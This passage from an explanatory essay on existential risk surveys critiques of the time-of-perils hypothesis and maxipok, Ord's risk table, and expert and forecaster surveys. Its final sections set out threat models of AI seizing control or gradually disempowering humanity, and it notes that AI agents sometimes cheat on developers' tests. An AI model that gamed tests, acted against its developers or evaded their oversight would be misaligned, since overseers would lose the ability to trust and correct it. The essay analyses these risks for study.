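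Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and the risk should eventually fall towards zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the risk, whereas pessimists worry mainly about new technologies. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The result also holds only if societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

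Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural disasters make up very little of the risk that pessimists fear. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but he expects that establishing them would take many millennia.

He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since his critics rely heavily on AI. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". But in *Extinction risk and longtermism* he argues that superintelligence is a different kind of risk from nuclear war. The danger of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist, whereas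 humanity may face the danger of creating superintelligence only once. A benign superintelligence might also remove the other risks. Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5 or 10% probability to something ensuring humanity's long-term survival.

Chappell, in *x-risk agnosticism*, imagines an AI that watches everyone and stops dangerous plots much more reliably than today's police. He does not call this likely, and he would want strong liberal protections against abuse. He uses the example to argue that we should spread our confidence over several models of the future instead of choosing one.

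An earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), concluded that the hypothesis is "probably false". That is not enough for someone who maximises expected value to dismiss it. A 1% chance of the 160v scenario contributes 1.6v, sixteen times the value of the same cut in the Simple Model, and Rendall's 5% chance contributes 8v. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the cut would be worth about 16,000v, and even a 1% chance of that would contribute 160v.

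The 1% figure also needs support. The scenario requires risk to be high now, to fall very steeply within two centuries, and to stay low for thousands of centuries afterwards. If each of these is doubtful, their combination could be much less likely than 1%. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* gives a low probability to one version of the AI-based story, and warns that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on chances below 1%. At some point, acting on such small chances raises the problem of fanaticism again. Thorstad has shown that a high risk today is not enough to give existential risk overwhelming priority. How much priority remains depends mostly on the probability of lasting safety, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

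Some defences of the hypothesis do not depend on AI. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) concludes that a world system of governance, if one emerged, would significantly reduce extinction risk, including the risk from pandemics and new technologies. But both such a system and Chappell's AI would give somebody or something a great deal of power over everyone else.

### When survival costs too much

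In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. One of their examples concerns whether safety is worth making the future less valuable. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would lower this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

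Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government. The two options are then worth

- without a world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- with a world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Removing the risk adds 0.01 and the loss of quality subtracts 0.05. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the world government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. The world government would be the better choice only if the extinction risk were above 5%.

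Maxipok would rarely go wrong like this if every likely future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that all sufficiently good civilisations might gradually converge on the best course. But an immortal dictator could discover what is morally best and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out.

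Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling, which any decent future would nearly reach. A hundred billion happy people on an unspoilt Earth may seem about as good as things could get. But there doesn't seem to be a matching limit on badness, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. If so, with around 10²² star systems within reach, even a tiny probability of filling them with suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, a conclusion that defenders of maxipok are unlikely to welcome.

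A third possibility is that the best use of resources produces a thousand times more value than almost any other likely use, so futures without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they think Dichotomy would still fail, because different groups may divide up the resources. If the people who wanted the best use controlled 30% of the stars, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and their share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

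Their argument also depends on the 5% loss lasting. If the world government fell after a thousand years and humanity lasted a billion years, the loss would be only 0.05 × 10⁻⁶, far less than the 0.01 gained. MacAskill and Assadi think some lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking the copies against backups. Groups that settle other stars might be able to defend them even against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, such as the legal rights of digital minds.

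Bostrom can reply that he offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample doesn't refute. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter version, under which any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. One can reject that version and still think maxipok is a better guide than most simple rules. Governments with different values can agree that they don't want everyone to die, but would struggle to agree on how to make the next billion years 5% better. If most bad lock-ins would reduce the future's value by far more than 5%, they already count as existential catastrophes.

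This reply is sound but incomplete, because a rule of thumb is only safe if people know when to stop using it. Maxipok is least reliable where safety requires a permanent concentration of power, and several proposed ways out of the time of perils would require one.

### Who decides for everyone

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the framework itself. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, a set of views that few people share. By defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, its supporters build these views into what looks like a neutral subject of study. A peaceful, low-technology world that lasted until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable might be a case of permanent stagnation for Bostrom, but someone who would be content with such a world need not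 think it a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethical questions of how bad that would be and what kinds of society are worth having. They also want much wider participation in decisions about what to do, partly because governments can use talk of extreme threats to justify extreme measures.

This objection applies less to the expected-value definitions discussed earlier, which do not require transhumanism because each person can supply their own view of what is valuable. But people will still disagree when they apply these definitions, because some will see lost potential where others see sensible restraint. Studying only extinction would avoid most of this disagreement, but it would leave out permanent tyranny, which many of the framework's critics also fear.

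Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is a good test of both complaints. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, some of them would have done it.

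Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Preventive policing, meaning the ability to stop nearly every dangerous act before it happens, would deal with destructive individuals. Global governance would deal with states that have strong incentives to strike first, or that each gain from an activity whose combined effects ruin everyone.

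Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video. Computers analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious activity. He says such powers could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that the reasons against creating them might outweigh the reasons in favour. He does not claim to know that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

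The complaint about hidden values does not apply well to the devastation of civilisation. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, which would now be about 1.2 billion people, or if world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. People can want to prevent either outcome without being transhumanists or caring about the distant future.

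The complaint about who decides is much stronger. An expert could estimate how much the panopticon would reduce the risk, but could not tell everyone else how much privacy and political freedom they should give up for it. In the world-government example, that judgment determines whether preventing a 1% risk is worthwhile. It is if the loss of freedom makes the future 0.5% worse, but not if it makes the future 5% worse. Wider participation would at least include the people who would have to live under the system. It would not guarantee a good decision, because future generations cannot vote and a majority could willingly choose Ord's "desired dystopia".

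### Harm now for a vast future

Émile P. Torres, who wrote the history of the field with Beard, has become one of its harshest critics. *Against Longtermism* (2021) argues that people who take a cosmic view of value will come to regard terrible suffering as trivial. Torres's example is a climate disaster that cuts the population by three quarters for two thousand years, which such people would see as a man of ninety sees a toe he stubbed in early childhood. Bostrom had written in 2002 that even the worst disasters so far were, for humanity as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

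Torres also fears that the arithmetic could justify atrocities, and quotes a warning from Haggstrom's *Here Be Dragons* (2016). Suppose the head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. By Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing the danger would save 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, while destroying Germany would kill about 84 million people. A president who took the calculation literally might order a nuclear attack.

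A consistent utilitarian could answer that a nuclear attack on Germany would raise the risk of existential catastrophe by far more than one in a million. On Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% per century and stays there, removing the danger saves only 10⁻⁶ × 5 × 10⁹ = 5,000 expected lives, so even counting lives would not justify the attack. Torres's objection therefore has most force against people who expect lasting safety after the present danger, because they place the most value on surviving it.

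Other defenders appeal to moral limits. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that people ought to do what is best for the far future, but they restrict the argument to cases where no serious moral constraint stands in the way. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill says that calculations which seem to justify serious harm are almost never right in practice, and that causing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would produce the best outcome. *The Precipice* likewise warns against fanaticism and against acting without integrity. But these limits come from outside the expected-value argument, so someone who accepts the argument without them has only practical reasons to avoid causing serious harm.

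Torres also makes a broader claim about the framework's origins in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), written with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI. The paper groups the framework with several overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s), singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same utopian ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can). They say this race is already harming people, for instance by exploiting workers and concentrating power, while talk of a distant utopia or apocalypse helps companies avoid responsibility. They would prefer engineers to build systems for specific purposes,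 which people can test properly.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the idea of existential risk from AI mainly "an ideological distraction" from surveillance and the extreme concentration of computing power.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), after Torres and Gebru began using the acronym but before they published their joint paper. They object that the acronym groups people with very different politics, including left-wing transhumanists, into a single conspiracy. Some of the people it covers also want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, while others want to stop anyone from building it.

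The history of these movements can help explain why researchers chose certain questions and why wealthy donors funded their research, but it cannot show that an engineered pandemic is unlikely or that advanced AI is safe. Similarly, a danger may be real even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit.

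## How likely an existential catastrophe is, and how much of the risk comes from AI

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six and breaks the figure down by cause.

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
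| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with human interests. "Other human-made risks" covers dangers such as permanent dystopias and nanotechnology. The rows add up to about 19%, a little more than Ord's total of one in six, because he rounded them and because more than one of these disasters could happen. AI makes up just over half of the sum.

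Ord reached these figures by weighing the evidence on each risk and then using his judgment, without a formal model. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he splits the AI figure into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying them gives 10%. Someone who now thinks such AI is 90% likely this century, and keeps Ord's 20%, gets 18%.

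Ord says he intends the numbers to show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That seems a narrow margin for events that have never happened. Some comparisons would still hold with errors that large. If he had overestimated AI risk by a factor of three and underestimated climate risk by the same factor, AI risk would still be about eleven times as high as climate risk. He also assumes that humanity will make some effort to protect itself, and says his figures would be substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

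In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord offered no new figures, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen, but nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last US–Russian arms treaty and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He saw a mixed picture for pandemics and AI. He was reassured that language models had learned a great deal about human values from text and were not inherently agents pursuing goals, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in the book. But the world's largest technology companies had started racing each other. Developers have since turned language models into agents, which weakens one of his reasons for reassurance.

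Earlier estimates were similar or higher. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that setting the probability below 25% "would be misguided", but he gave no time limit, so his figure is not directly comparable with Ord's. In 2013, he wrote that estimates of 10–20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question. He cited an informal 2008 poll, mostly of academics, in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The poll came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where Ord also worked, so the agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right.

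### What humanity's survival can show

The evidence is much better for natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. This argument covers undiscovered natural dangers as well as known ones. But at a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance of surviving would have been 37%, so establishing a figure as low as Ord's 1 in 10,000 takes further evidence, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

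Using our own survival as evidence of safety is also a problem. If natural disasters wiped out life on 999 of a thousand planets like Earth, the people on the last one would look back on an unbroken record of survival and might conclude that their planet was safe. Bostrom and two colleagues called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. It hides past disasters that would have prevented anyone from being here to study them. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it does not bias estimates in this way. One reason to agree with him is that people are more likely to exist on a safe planet, so their existence is some evidence of safety. For asteroids, scientists can partly avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon.

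The doomsday argument is an attempt to use our place in history to estimate the risk. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If we are a random sample of everyone who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5%, in which case no more than 2 trillion people will ever live. Bostrom thinks the argument may be sound in theory, but that some of its conditions do not hold in our case.

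Bostrom sees more promise in an argument from the absence of any sign of aliens. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space, there must be at least one extremely improbable step. If that step is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, we may be past the worst. If it is ahead, most civilisations like ours probably destroy themselves. Finding independently evolved life on Mars would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. Bostrom thinks we can currently infer little about our chances from this argument.

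None of this helps much with new technology. People have lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century and have never lived with superintelligence. For some new dangers, such as physics experiments, scientists can calculate that a disaster is almost impossible, but the calculation may be wrong. Suppose they put the risk at 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the original estimate.

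### Asking experts and forecasters

There is no track record from which to estimate the likelihood of an existential catastrophe, so researchers have asked people for their opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some of them were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

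AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in an *FAQ* from October 2025 that the median was also 5% for other versions of the question, except one for which it was 10%. That version specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. This is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers.

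*Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses how people can judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In a 1982 experiment, psychologists asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations were. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the second scenario is a special case of the first. Detailed stories about an AI takeover could mislead people in the same way. Bostrom also worries that films and novels make dramatic disasters seem more likely than dull ones.

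Yudkowsky also describes scope neglect, which affects people's concern about a disaster more than their estimate of its probability. In one study, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Someone with the same habit might treat extinction as only slightly worse than a war that killed millions.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get better estimates, and described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five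 years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters also ranked the other dangers differently from Ord. They thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times that from nuclear war.

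Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The choice of participants may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. The question's format probably has less effect on experts with settled views, but the organisers did not test this.

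By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The more worried experts came closer on that question, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended current trends. These results therefore give little guidance on whose long-term estimates to trust.

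The Forecasting Research Institute has since run other exercises that focus on AI. In one, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to discuss why. Another is a continuing panel of experts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them to assume either that AI would progress slowly until 2030 and remain a capable assistant, or that it would progress rapidly and match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

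| Who gave the estimate | Outcome caused by AI | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Worried group in the discussion of 22 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
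| Sceptical group in the discussion of 22 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

Some of these differences arise because the surveys asked different questions. Humanity could recover from the deaths of 10% of its members, so the panel's figures include disasters that are not existential. They also leave out a takeover that killed hardly anyone. But the two groups in the 22-person discussion answered the same question, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, so an average would not reflect what either group believes.

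In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the panel attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid. Ord's estimate of "just over half" falls between these two figures.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI researchers' question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This is not independent support for Ord's figure, because developers trained the models on human writing that probably included published estimates, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

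### Climate change as a risk factor

Ord's low figure for climate change covers only catastrophes that warming causes directly. He found good evidence that no amount of carbon dioxide could make the Earth as hot as Venus, although some models leave open a lesser runaway effect that would add about 40°C. His 2024 talk gave two reasons for thinking the risk is now lower. People have reduced the danger by cutting emissions, which are well below the worst scenario that scientists had used. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, so extreme warming was always less likely than it had seemed.

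Luke Kemp and colleagues, in *Climate Endgame* (2022), argue that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They are concerned with indirect effects, such as famine, disease and war, and damage that would make it harder to recover from another disaster. In a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Those places would include parts of two nuclear powers.

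Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate researchers already focus too much on extreme cases, because so many studies use an emissions scenario that is no longer plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that disaster remains possible at lower emissions. The critics are right about the scenario, and their point weakens the figure of two billion, but it does not rule out that moderate warming could start a war.

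Ord calls something a risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely. His main example is war between great powers, which he thinks adds more than one percentage point to existential risk this century. This is over ten times his estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war, because rival powers might also develop engineered pathogens or rush to build dangerous AI.

Climate change could work the same way. Suppose severe warming has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk from everything else from 16% to 18%. Climate change would then add 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points of risk, twice Ord's direct estimate. These numbers are invented, and Kemp and colleagues do not give a probability either. The extra risk should not go into the climate row of Ord's table, because the rows for pandemics, war and AI should already include it.

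### How AI fits into the framework

AI has been part of the framework from the start. In Bostrom's 2002 classification, a badly programmed superintelligence could cause a "bang" if it killed everyone while turning the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. It could also cause a "shriek" if it took over and created a world that achieved little of what was possible and desirable. He ranked it fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

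Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a certain situation, from step risks, which come from leaving it. Asteroids pose a state risk, which grows the longer humanity is exposed to it. Creating superintelligence poses a step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, and the danger depends mainly on how the change is made.

The difference between state risk and transition risk affects how long people should wait before building superintelligence. Suppose other dangers pose a state risk of 0.1% a year, and superintelligence would end them but has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Over a 50-year wait, the state risk adds up to about 4.9%. On these numbers, waiting improves the chance of survival only if people use the time to cut the transition risk from 10% to below about 5.4%.

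This picture assumes that the danger comes at one moment. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such a risk "decisive" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). An example is a superintelligence that suddenly seizes control to pursue a goal its makers did not intend. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up. For example, AI-generated disinformation might destroy trust in institutions while automation causes economic turmoil. A cyberattack on power grids, which a healthier society would have survived, might then cause a permanent collapse. An accumulative risk is more like a state risk, because it grows as the harms continue.

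*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a scenario in which, without any disaster, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. It is unclear how much of this risk Ord's 10% estimate includes. *The Precipice* mentions both a gradual shift to an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse of AI, but focuses on AI systems seizing control.

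A decisive AI catastrophe requires several things to happen: developers build a system capable of taking over, the system acts against their wishes, they fail to notice or stop it in time, and the result is permanent. Evidence from current systems usually bears on only one of these steps. For example, AI agents sometimes cheat on developers' tests, which is good evidence that they can act against their developers' wishes. But the rate at which they cheat is not the probability of a catastrophe, because cheating on a test is far from seizing power.

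As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path to catastrophe. Suppose new evidence that AI systems are hard to monitor persuades everyone to raise their estimate of the chance that developers fail to stop a dangerous one from 20% to 40%. Someone who thinks the other steps have a 25% chance of all happening should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, while someone who puts that chance at 0.5% should raise theirs from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both estimates double, but they still differ by a factor of fifty.
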